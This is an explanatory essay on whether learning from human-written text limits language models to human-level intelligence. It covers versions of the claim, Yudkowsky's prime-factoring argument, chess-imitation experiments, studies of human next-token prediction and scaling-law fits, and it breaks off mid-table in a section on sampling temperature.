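# Does training on human-written text hold language models to human-level intelligence?

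## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. Many people infer that these models can become at most as intelligent as the people who wrote it. In April 2023, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, asked whether a model that learns from human writing wouldn't just get ever closer to human intelligence without passing it. The reader granted that more training helps, but said the training set "only knows so much". *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same idea coming up in small talk at a housewarming party. The idea also has serious defenders among AI researchers.

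People who make this inference mean different things by it, and a result can refute one version without refuting another. Telling the versions apart takes some knowledge of how developers make these models.

### How developers make a language model

Training begins with next-token prediction. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token the writer used would have had a higher probability. The error for each prediction, called surprise, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the writer's token. It is 2 bits if that probability was 1/4, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and about 0.15 bits if it was 0.9.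 The average surprise over the text is the cross-entropy loss, and the only objective of this stage of training is to lower it.

The training loss contains no term for truth or quality. If a writer gets a sum wrong, the model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong answer. In this sense, this stage of training is imitation, because the model learns to reproduce the choices in its data whether or not they were good.

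Developers call this first and broadest stage pretraining, and they call the resulting model a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training turns it into an assistant. In part of that training, the model again learns by imitation, this time from examples of good answers. In another part, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and each kind of attempt becomes more or less likely depending on the reward it receives.

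The reward may come from people who rate the model's outputs, sometimes with only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that these people mainly train a reward function, which then scores the model's attempts automatically. The reward may also come from a mechanical check, such as a proof checker, a known answer or a program's tests, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Developers use verifiable rewards heavily for reasoning models, which learn through RL to write out long working before they answer. Pretraining treats whatever the human writer did as correct, but a verifiable reward gives full credit to any attempt that passes the check, including one that no person would have made.

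### Three versions of the claim

The broadest version, the task claim, is that next-token prediction rewards nothing beyond human ability, so training does not push models past that level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents, in order to dispute it, a short mathematical argument that seems to support this claim. Let Q be the process that generates the text and P the model's probabilities. The expected loss, E[−log P(X)] for text X drawn from Q, is lowest when P = Q. A perfect model of human text would therefore match the process that produced it, and no model could score better. Finzi and colleagues grant that one could reasonably conclude from this that pretraining on human data cannot take a model past human intelligence. Their counterexamples use artificial data, not human text. The general reply to the task claim is that predicting a text can require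 more ability than writing it did.

The information claim is that text may hold too little information for any learner, however good, to get more out of it than people already know. The reader on the forum argued this too, and compared text to a CT scan, which can show a tumour but not which gene mutated, because the image lacks the resolution. People also know how to do many things that they never write down. Classical information theory appears to support this claim, since on its definitions no deterministic computation adds information to its input. But Finzi and colleagues point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information, so the classical definitions must leave out something that matters. The strength of the information claim therefore depends heavily on the subject. Reasoning about the contents of a library cannot reveal the sequence of a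 gene that nobody has sequenced and no book describes, but it may yield a theorem that none of the books contain.

The imitation-only claim is more modest: imitation by itself stops near the human level, but other training, especially RL, need not stop there. One of the replies to the 2023 question suggested that pretraining has a ceiling and that RL afterwards takes the model past it. A superhuman language model would not count against this claim if the extra ability came from RL.

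### Silver and Sutton's argument

The best-known case for the imitation-only claim is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two specialists in reinforcement learning. Silver helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Sutton co-wrote the field's leading textbook. They grant that a model can become competent at much of what people do by imitating them, but argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many of the fields that matter. The word "likely" leaves room for exceptions, and so does the restriction to many fields instead of all of them.

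One reason they give is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the sources that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that there is a ceiling at the human level, because a model that runs out of text stops improving at whatever level it has reached.

A deeper reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing data cannot capture them. This applies the information claim to discovery. Silver and Sutton support it with a thought experiment about an agent that learned to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of its day. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem through animism five thousand years ago, in theistic terms a thousand years ago, and with Newton's mechanics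 three hundred years ago. People got past these stages by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and an agent that cannot do the same will, they argue, only repeat existing knowledge. The example is persuasive for physics, where progress depended on new observations, but less so for mathematics, where it often did not.

Silver and Sutton argue that RL also has a ceiling when the reward comes from people who judge an answer before seeing its consequences, because the model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. To get past this ceiling, they argue, a model needs a reward from the environment, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material. Their argument would therefore apply to a chatbot whose only RL came from thumbs up and thumbs down, as it does to models trained only to imitate human text.

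Both men have since founded companies on this view. Investors valued Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5 billion by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton rates language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and his co-founder. Some researchers at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree and still expect language models to advance much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

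Sutskever disputed even the imitation-only claim when Patel put it to him in 2023. He argued that a capable enough model, having learned from ordinary people how thoughts and traits produce behaviour, might extrapolate to what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", but offered no experiment to support it. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and the years from 2026 a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This is a view about where further progress will come from, and it does not retract his earlier point.

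Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two questions. One is whether anything in principle stops a model from surpassing the humans it learns from, and the other is whether present methods and data are enough for it to do so. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, confidently states that nothing in principle stops it. Its writers were more cautious about present methods. In early 2025 they thought language models were "not quite there yet", and they later added a note that models had begun to do novel mathematical work.

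### Four meanings of "human level"

"Human level" can refer to at least four different standards, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

The lowest of these levels is that of a typical person. Sutskever had something like this in mind when he told Patel that the average college undergraduate is an AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI of broadly human ability). A ceiling at this level was never plausible, because the training text includes the work of specialists in every field, and a model predicts each token from the context before it rather than averaging its sources. If a passage opens like a cardiology paper, the model should continue it as a cardiologist would. A model that only imitated the right writer at the right moment would outperform a typical person on most written tasks.

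Much the same holds if the standard is a specialist, meaning a competent professional such as a working doctor or programmer. Imitation might make a model as good as the specialist at any one task. Across many tasks the model would do better than any one specialist, since nobody practises cardiology, tax law and compiler design together. Breadth is different from skill at each task, though, and some definitions concern only breadth. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. That definition requires a system to have every human capability but does not specify how good it must be at each.

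It is an open question whether training on human-written text keeps language models from surpassing the best specialist in each field. The best mathematician alive wrote only a small part of the mathematics in the training text, and a faithful copy of that person would be no better than the original. To surpass that person, a model would have to combine sources, avoid their errors or find something new.

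The highest standard is humanity working together, with its division of labour, laboratories and centuries of accumulated results. Kim uses this standard in *Sand vs. protein*, defining artificial superintelligence as AI that could surpass the intellectual abilities of all humanity combined. Kahn, writing about Silver's plans, describes superintelligence as AI smarter than any human and potentially smarter than all of humanity, which spans two standards.

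Whether models are held to human level depends on whether "human level" means one person or humanity as a whole. In a statement on the website of NVIDIA, a business partner of his company, Silver said that researchers have largely solved the problem of building systems that know everything people already know, and that the harder problem is discovery. The ceiling he describes is therefore near the recorded knowledge of humanity, which is far more than a typical person knows and broader than what any specialist knows. A model could correctly be called superhuman by the first standard and capped at human level by the second.

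The most useful standard for testing the claim is the best living person at a given task. A model can beat a lower standard by copying someone better, and we seldom have a score for what humanity can do working together, which would be a higher one.

### The claim as a curve

The forum reader's word "asymptotically" has a simple mathematical form:

C(x) = H − a·x^(−b)

Here C is the model's score on a task, x is the amount of human text it has learned from (with the model's size growing in step), and H is the human level. The constant a is the gap between model and human at x = 1, and the positive constant b sets how fast the gap closes. As x grows, a·x^(−b) shrinks towards zero, so C rises towards H without reaching it.

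The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The middle column has a ceiling of 100, which is the best person's score. The right-hand column follows the same kind of curve, but with a ceiling of 130.

| Training text (x) | 100 − 60·x^(−0.3) | 130 − 90·x^(−0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 | 100.2 |
| 10,000 | 96.2 | 109.4 |

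With the ceiling at 100, each tenfold increase in text halves the remaining gap, and no amount of text produces a score of 101. But over the first hundredfold increase, the two curves stay within about two points of each other, a difference that ordinary test noise could hide. Shrinking gains are weak evidence for a human ceiling because both curves flatten, including the one with the higher ceiling. Results from further increases in text would be more informative. Scores above H would count against a human ceiling, while scores that stayed just below H as the text increased many times over would support one.

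Progress can also seem to reach an asymptote when the text runs out or when the test has a maximum score. If the text runs out at x = 1,000, progress stops at 92.4 on one curve and at 100.2 on the other, but the model has not reached its ceiling in either case. A test with a maximum score flattens every curve near that maximum, regardless of how well the model could do on harder questions.

Another way to check the claim is to compare performance across several tasks. If human text sets the ceiling, performance on each task, such as chess or translation, should level off near that of the best humans. If it levels off above the best humans on some tasks and well below them on others, the limit more likely comes from the models or the tests.

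### What would refute each version

The task claim is universal, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. This would be a kind of human text that a predictor forecasts better if it knows or can do more than the writer. Finding one requires an argument about the loss but no trained model. A weak model does not support the claim either, since training can fail to produce an ability that the task would have rewarded.

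A model would provide evidence against the information claim if it learned from text up to a certain date and then correctly answered a question that nobody could answer at that date, with the answer confirmed afterwards. Researchers would have to rule out that the answer had leaked into the training text. A new theorem would show that text contains more than its writers had worked out from it, but not whether text is enough to answer questions that only a measurement can settle. RL complicates this test less when the reward comes from a proof checker, because a checker applies known rules and adds no observations of the world.

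The imitation-only claim needs the most careful test. A model trained without any reward would refute it by outperforming the best person at a task through the quality of its work, not merely its speed or breadth. A reasoning model trained with RL would not be enough, even if it beat every living mathematician, because Silver and Sutton expect RL with the right rewards to produce such results. A model that outperforms all the amateurs in its training data shows only that imitators can exceed their sources, and perhaps no further than the level of better players whom they never saw.

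Commercial chatbots are poor subjects for such a test. Most have had some form of RL, and developers increasingly pretrain new models on synthetic data (text written by other models), which can pass on the effects of RL. Board games are better suited because researchers can train a small network only on games by human players of a known rating, then rate its play on the same scale as theirs.

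## Is predicting human text a task that stops at human ability?

The argument that predicting human text stops at human ability starts from a theorem that expected loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the process that generated the text. It then assumes that matching a writer's probabilities takes no more ability than the writer had, but that assumption is false for some kinds of text.

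### Writing a line and predicting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the best-known counterexample in his essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He writes that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". A person can write this line by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that predicts from left to right receives 8633 first, so it has to factor 8633 to give 89 a high probability and lower its loss.

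With four digits this is easy. With two primes of 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody has published a method by which today's computers could factor the product within a lifetime. A model that can't factor the product must spread its probability over all the primes of that length, so its loss on the first prime is nearly 1,000 bits. A model that can factor it has a loss of about 1 bit, because it can't predict which of the two primes the writer put first. The second prime adds almost nothing to either model's loss if the model can divide the product by the first.

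The theorem about the lowest loss still holds here. But the writer knew the primes before computing the product, while the model sees the product first. To assign the right probabilities, the model has to reverse the writer's procedure, which can be far harder than carrying it out. Yudkowsky's other mathematical example is a hash function, a scrambling procedure that anyone can compute but that, if it is well designed, nobody can feasibly reverse. A list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, takes seconds to make but is practically impossible to predict.

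Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. The example shows only that predicting text can be harder than generating it, and he spends the rest of the essay looking for the same asymmetry in ordinary writing. For instance, people make mistakes in speech without any skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about them. People also spend hours or days on a text that a model must predict with a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. Scientific papers and news stories report experimental results and events that perhaps no human could have predicted.

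His simplest case is someone who is asked to make up random words and ends with "mongo". The speaker could have said anything, so a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% probability in advance would need to know an enormous amount about the speaker. It wouldn't become less intelligent by using that knowledge to play the speaker's part.

Predicting human text is harder than producing text that passes for human. Yudkowsky compares next-token prediction with the training of generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network learns to produce output that a second network can't tell from real examples. Any realistic output is good enough there, whereas a language model in training is scored only on the probability it gave to what the writer wrote. He concludes that next-token prediction is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it came to think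 like humans.

### What text records besides its writers

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reaches the same answer by considering where the text comes from, whereas Yudkowsky's primes example relies on the order in which the text presents things. Nardo argues that although people typed the text, much of what they typed has causes outside them, and a model that predicts the text perfectly must capture those causes too.

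Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any person. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better than a model with only human skill, even if a person put the games online. Someone could test whether a model had learned to play at that level without looking inside it. They could give it a heading for a game between two Stockfish engines, followed by the moves so far, and play whatever move it predicts next.

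A commenter on the post added two examples, the results sections of papers and records of stock prices. The commenter pointed out that people wouldn't have needed to run the experiments if they could predict the results. Nardo also sets out the opposing case. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the text, and a model can predict the text without knowing it. This is correct, but it applies only to what people haven't recorded, and they have recorded a great deal that they didn't understand or couldn't have predicted.

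Nardo does not claim that a language model can learn superhuman chess, since the network's design may not allow it. Another commenter objected that training on good chess moves had not yet produced even human-level play without reinforcement learning. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested a version of this claim by measuring how much of Stockfish's skill a network could acquire by imitation alone.

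The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates with a cross-entropy loss. To play, a network rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one. Unlike Stockfish, it does not explicitly search through possible continuations.

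The table gives results for three sizes of network and for Stockfish under the time limit used to generate the training data. The ratings use Elo, the standard rating system for chess, and come from a tournament among the programs. The puzzles are positions with a known winning sequence, and only 1.33% of their starting positions also appeared in the training data.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
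|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. The experiment shows a network learning from a non-human source, since the positions came from human games but all the evaluations of moves came from the chess engine Stockfish. It doesn't show superhuman play, because the rating is within the human range.

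That supports Nardo's point, with two reservations. First, these networks learned from Stockfish's ratings of every legal move, while an ordinary game record shows only the move that someone played, so internet text is much worse training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned chess from text, reached a rating of only 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Second, the networks stayed 412 Elo points below Stockfish, a gap at which the standard formula gives the weaker player about 8.5 points from 100 games. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters gained only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a different design or better training instead of a larger network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later network that learned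 from Stockfish 17 in the same way, again without search.

### What the task rewards and what training can reach

A long critical reply posted under Yudkowsky's essay begins by agreeing with him that predicting the next token on the internet "absolutely does not imply" a cap at human-level intelligence. The critic adds elsewhere in the reply that the task has no upper limit of difficulty, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about what follows from this.

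The critic first objects to the idea that the training task is harder than being a human. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report next. Doing this perfectly is as hard as predicting text perfectly, because a person's senses may take in anything in the observable universe. The critic gives the example of a friend who needed a mental model of enormous numbers of particle collisions to analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. On this view, Yudkowsky had compared perfect text prediction with living a human life well enough to get by.

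Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had meant something narrower. He was responding to people who think that training on human text can't produce abilities humans lack, because imitating humans would never require them. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve. The essay's main argument still holds. A model that already has human ability can still lower its loss by predicting better, which is enough to refute the claim that the task stops at human ability.

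The critic's other objection matters more for what models will do in practice. We can learn from a loss function what training would reward, but very little about what the trained system will be like. Some people are motivated to predict winning lottery numbers, but imagining a mind that could succeed teaches us little about those people. Real predictors have limited resources and must use them where they improve predictions. If an error that Yudkowsky says a model must foresee is systematic, predicting it by copying the process that produced it often takes the fewest resources. Predicting a random error may take more resources than any realistic system has. A predictor with limited resources may therefore end up working much like an imitator, at least where imitation takes few resources.

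Another reply makes the point with an altered game of rock paper scissors, in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games just by choosing moves at random.

The list of primes is a similar case. Training makes small changes to a network's numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a model with half of a method for factoring large numbers predicts the primes no better than a model with no method. A model could therefore incur a loss of 1,000 bits on every such line throughout training without getting closer to the skill. Chess can be learned in small steps, because a slightly better player predicts Stockfish's moves slightly better. How far a model gets beyond human ability depends on whether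 partial progress improves its predictions, as well as on the size of the network and the amount of data.

One commenter saw no reason to think that existing architectures could become such good predictors at any realistic size. Others answered that no one knows whether current methods can reach dangerous levels of ability. Yudkowsky's argument can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns only what the loss rewards.

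To predict how a news story turns out, a model might draw directly on what it has absorbed about such stories, or it might predict the next steps of a person reasoning about the story and follow them to the answer. In the second case the model is copying human methods, so its best thinking could stay close to human thinking for a long time, even though better thinking would improve its predictions. Which method contributes more to a model's useful abilities is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

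We can't infer how a model works from its training objective alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. The blog post also describes research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, a method that would be hard to guess from the instruction to predict the next token. For the same reason, being trained to predict the next token is not evidence that a model has a low ceiling, or that it has surpassed people, even if the task itself has no ceiling.

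### Can text show what lies behind it?

The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who compared text to a CT scan was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's essay, which describes text as the shadow of the process that produced it. The reader asked how anyone could know that the shadow holds enough information to reconstruct the thought, given how little of a thought reaches the page. Physicists face the same problem when they infer an object's structure from the way it scatters waves, because several structures may fit the measurements equally well. The reader also doubted that a model could learn the laws of physics from human writing well enough to discover anything new, because that writing is full of errors.

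This objection holds for some text but not for the rest. When the text doesn't determine the answer, more intelligence won't supply it, and a model can at best assign the right odds. Yudkowsky's example of the primes is the opposite extreme, because the product fully determines both factors. A model that fails to predict them has all the information it needs but too little computation. The text may also determine a new theorem, but it doesn't determine the sequence of a gene that no one has sequenced.

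A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, none of which shows a cross-section of the body, and a computer works out the cross-section by combining them. Similarly, a large collection of text contains many partial descriptions of the same things by people who made different mistakes, so a poor description in one text need not limit what a model learns about the thing described. But combining descriptions helps only with things that left some trace in the text.

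When the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word, no human or machine can predict that word with certainty, so prediction accuracy has a limit. Experiments can help show whether this limit is near human ability, starting with tests of how well people predict the next word.

### How well people predict the next token

People write better than the small language models of 2019 did, so one might expect them to predict text better too. A widely cited 2020 presentation claimed that they do, giving a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely options.

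Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the estimate of human prediction ability to its source and rejected it. The estimate came from people's judgements of how human various sentences sounded, not from measurements of how well people predict text. Earlier researchers had fitted a curve to the judgements for a few weak models and extended it far beyond the data, to the point where the sentences would sound fully human.

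In one of two experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, 60 people played an online game in which they worked through a passage of ordinary web text, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

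Some of the gap came from the format, because tokens are often fragments of words and the players hadn't studied how the software divides text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether the fragments had confused people or the filter had also removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

The guessing game also departs from the task that models train on, because a model must assign a probability to every possible token. No one can do that for a vocabulary of 50,000. So in their other experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues inferred people's probabilities from comparisons. A participant saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one of which was the true next token, and chose from 11 levels of confidence between 1% and 99%. Each answer gives a ratio r(x, y), meaning how many times more likely the person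 finds token x than the true token y. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, the person's probability for the true token is

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all tokens x, including y itself. With a vocabulary of three tokens and ratios of 2, 0.5 and 1 (the last for y compared with itself), the sum is 3.5 and h(y) is about 29%. With 50,000 tokens, the researchers could not ask about each one. They took a sample of likely alternatives from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for the way they had chosen them. A scoring rule gave participants the highest expected score for reporting their real ratios.

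People again did worse than GPT-2-small, but this estimate is less secure than the guessing result. It rests on 1,640 comparisons over only 120 passages, and it assumes that all participants share the same probabilities. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand. People are also bad at putting numbers on their confidence, which the method penalizes heavily, so part of the gap may come from poor calibration rather than poor prediction. Still, the two experiments have different weaknesses, and people did worse than the models in both. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Ariel Goldstein and co-workers, in which 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript correctly and GPT-2 predicted 36%.

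These models are now old and tiny, and the gap has grown since. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews the evidence from psychology, where researchers use language models to study how people read. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so a model that predicts as people do should assign low probability to those same words. Until about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times better. Among newer models, the more accurate ones match reading times worse, because they assign high probability to words that ordinary readers don't expect.

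Researchers can also measure what people expect with the cloze task, in which people fill in the missing word of a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___". The share of people who give a word serves as its human probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares a large set of these answers with the predictions of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The version with 2.8 billion parameters, small by present standards, matched the human answers most closely. Neither publication repeats the 2022 contest with current models, but Oh and Linzen conclude that today's models are far more accurate than human readers.

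They attribute most of this to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models retain much more of their training text than people do of what they read. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model will predict "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. A model also has exact access to every earlier word of a long document, so it can more easily predict the return of a minor character after hundreds of pages of a Russian novel. These advantages help a model predict text better than a person can, but they don't make it better at thinking.

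### Where the loss curve levels off

People's score at next-token prediction, then, is a level that models passed years ago. Researchers can also estimate where the improvement would end, using a scaling law: a formula fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

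L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only E, the irreducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that these constants fitted best: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They measured loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm in place of the base-2 logarithm, so that one nat equals about 1.44 bits. Their own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

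L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28
 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
 ≈ 1.94 nats, or about 2.8 bits per token.

By this estimate, nearly seven-eighths of Chinchilla's loss was irreducible. The model's limited size accounted for 0.083 nats of the rest, and its limited amount of training text accounted for 0.163 nats.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the data points off a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original constants didn't fit those points well, and their margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The new estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to a model the size of Chinchilla and to models with 10 and 100 times as many parameters and tokens.

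| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.75 for the largest of these models, but under the 2024 constants no model of this kind could get that low. The two fits rely on essentially the same experiments. They disagree because E is extrapolated to models that nobody has built, and small changes in the fitted curve change the value of E.

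The formula has the same shape as the curve for the forum reader's claim, but its limit is E instead of the human level H, and E was estimated without measuring human performance. E describes how unpredictable a body of text is, given the words that come before. A loss of 1.69 nats is the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens, and some of that uncertainty exists because writers could reasonably have continued in several ways. If the experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues are right, people have a higher loss on web text than GPT-2-small. A curve falling towards E would then pass the human level on its way down, with no change in the formula at that point.

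E also depends on the mixture of text and on how the software divides words into tokens, so a value from one study doesn't carry over to another. A fitted E can be higher than the true limit on prediction, because it comes from networks of one general design. For example, a page of hashes and their original texts looks like noise to such a network, even though each hash very nearly determines the text that follows. The fit would count those pages as irreducible, although a predictor with unlimited computing power could get them almost entirely right.

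### Why a lower loss need not mean a more able model

A model can have a lower loss than humans without exceeding their ability. GPT-2-small beat people at predicting text, yet people write more coherent text than it does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor needs the probabilities of all of them, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Much of a model's advantage comes from estimating the probabilities of rare names, stock phrases and quirks of formatting.

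The loss is also an average over every token, so skills that matter on only a few tokens barely affect it. Suppose that one token in ten million depends on a difficult kind of mathematical insight, and that having the insight lowers a model's loss on each of those tokens by 10 bits. The average loss falls by only a millionth of a bit. Going from the first row of the table to the third lowers the loss by about a quarter of a bit with the 2022 constants, and the formula doesn't show whether any of that comes from mathematics. Two models with equal losses may differ widely in what they can do, and rare skills may change a lot even as the loss curve flattens.

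A model that predicts human text well may still make compounding mistakes when it generates text. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay raised this point, restating an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. During pretraining, a model predicts each next token in text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output. One mistake puts it in a situation that human text seldom contains, and further mistakes may follow. The commenter gave the example of ChatGPT in 2023, which would wrongly state in a chess commentary that a player had captured the queen, continue as if this were true, and end up suggesting nonsensical moves. Others replied that people also make false starts, then notice and correct them, and that a model could learn to do the same. Reinforcement learning has since given models this kind of practice, because it trains them on their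 own attempts.

Loss on human text is a weaker guide to today's systems than it was to the base models of 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to recommend roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now far exceed that ratio because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's total, and its smallest version has only 8 billion parameters. Later training stages also shift a model's probabilities away from ordinary human writing, so it can become worse at predicting web text while becoming better at answering questions. A reviewer who returned to Yudkowsky's essay in 2024 thought the question of what a model could do if trained only to predict human text had already become academic.

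## Can a model outperform the people whose text it imitates?

A model can predict a chess player's moves better than any person could and still play no better than that player. Whether it plays better depends on how it uses its predictions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as transcending its sources if it earns a higher average reward than every expert whose output it learned from. An "expert" is anyone who contributed data, including a poor chess player. The paper's first result supports the view that imitation limits a model to the level of its sources.

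### Why a perfect imitator can't beat its best source

Suppose that k experts answer questions, and that an expert picked at random answers each question in the training data. Let f_i(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss matches the mixture of all the experts, so its own probabilities f̂ are

f̂(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

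Let R be the average reward, such as the share of correct answers. R weights each answer by its probability, so the reward of the mixture is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̂) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the largest R(f_i)

If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%, according to Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues. This limits the model to the average of its sources, whereas the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed only that it can't exceed the best of them.

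The proof assumes unlimited training data and a model that can fit any function, so poor learning doesn't explain the shortfall. It also assumes that any question could appear in training, that every expert is equally likely to answer it, and that the model gives each answer with the probability it predicts for that answer. The assumption about experts doesn't hold for real text, since lawyers write more about law than cardiologists do. The last assumption doesn't have to hold either, because anyone who runs a model can change how it picks answers by adjusting one setting.

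### Low temperature as a majority vote

That setting is the temperature, τ. Before choosing an output, the software that runs a language model usually raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls, the most probable answer gains at the expense of the others, and near zero the model gives no other answer. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same result near zero.)

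Suppose one source answers 60% of questions correctly and spreads the errors evenly over four wrong answers, so each has a probability of 10%. Another source is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The table shows how often a perfect imitator of each source would be right if the pattern were the same on every question.

| Temperature | Source right 60%, errors spread over four answers | Source right 40%, always the same mistake |
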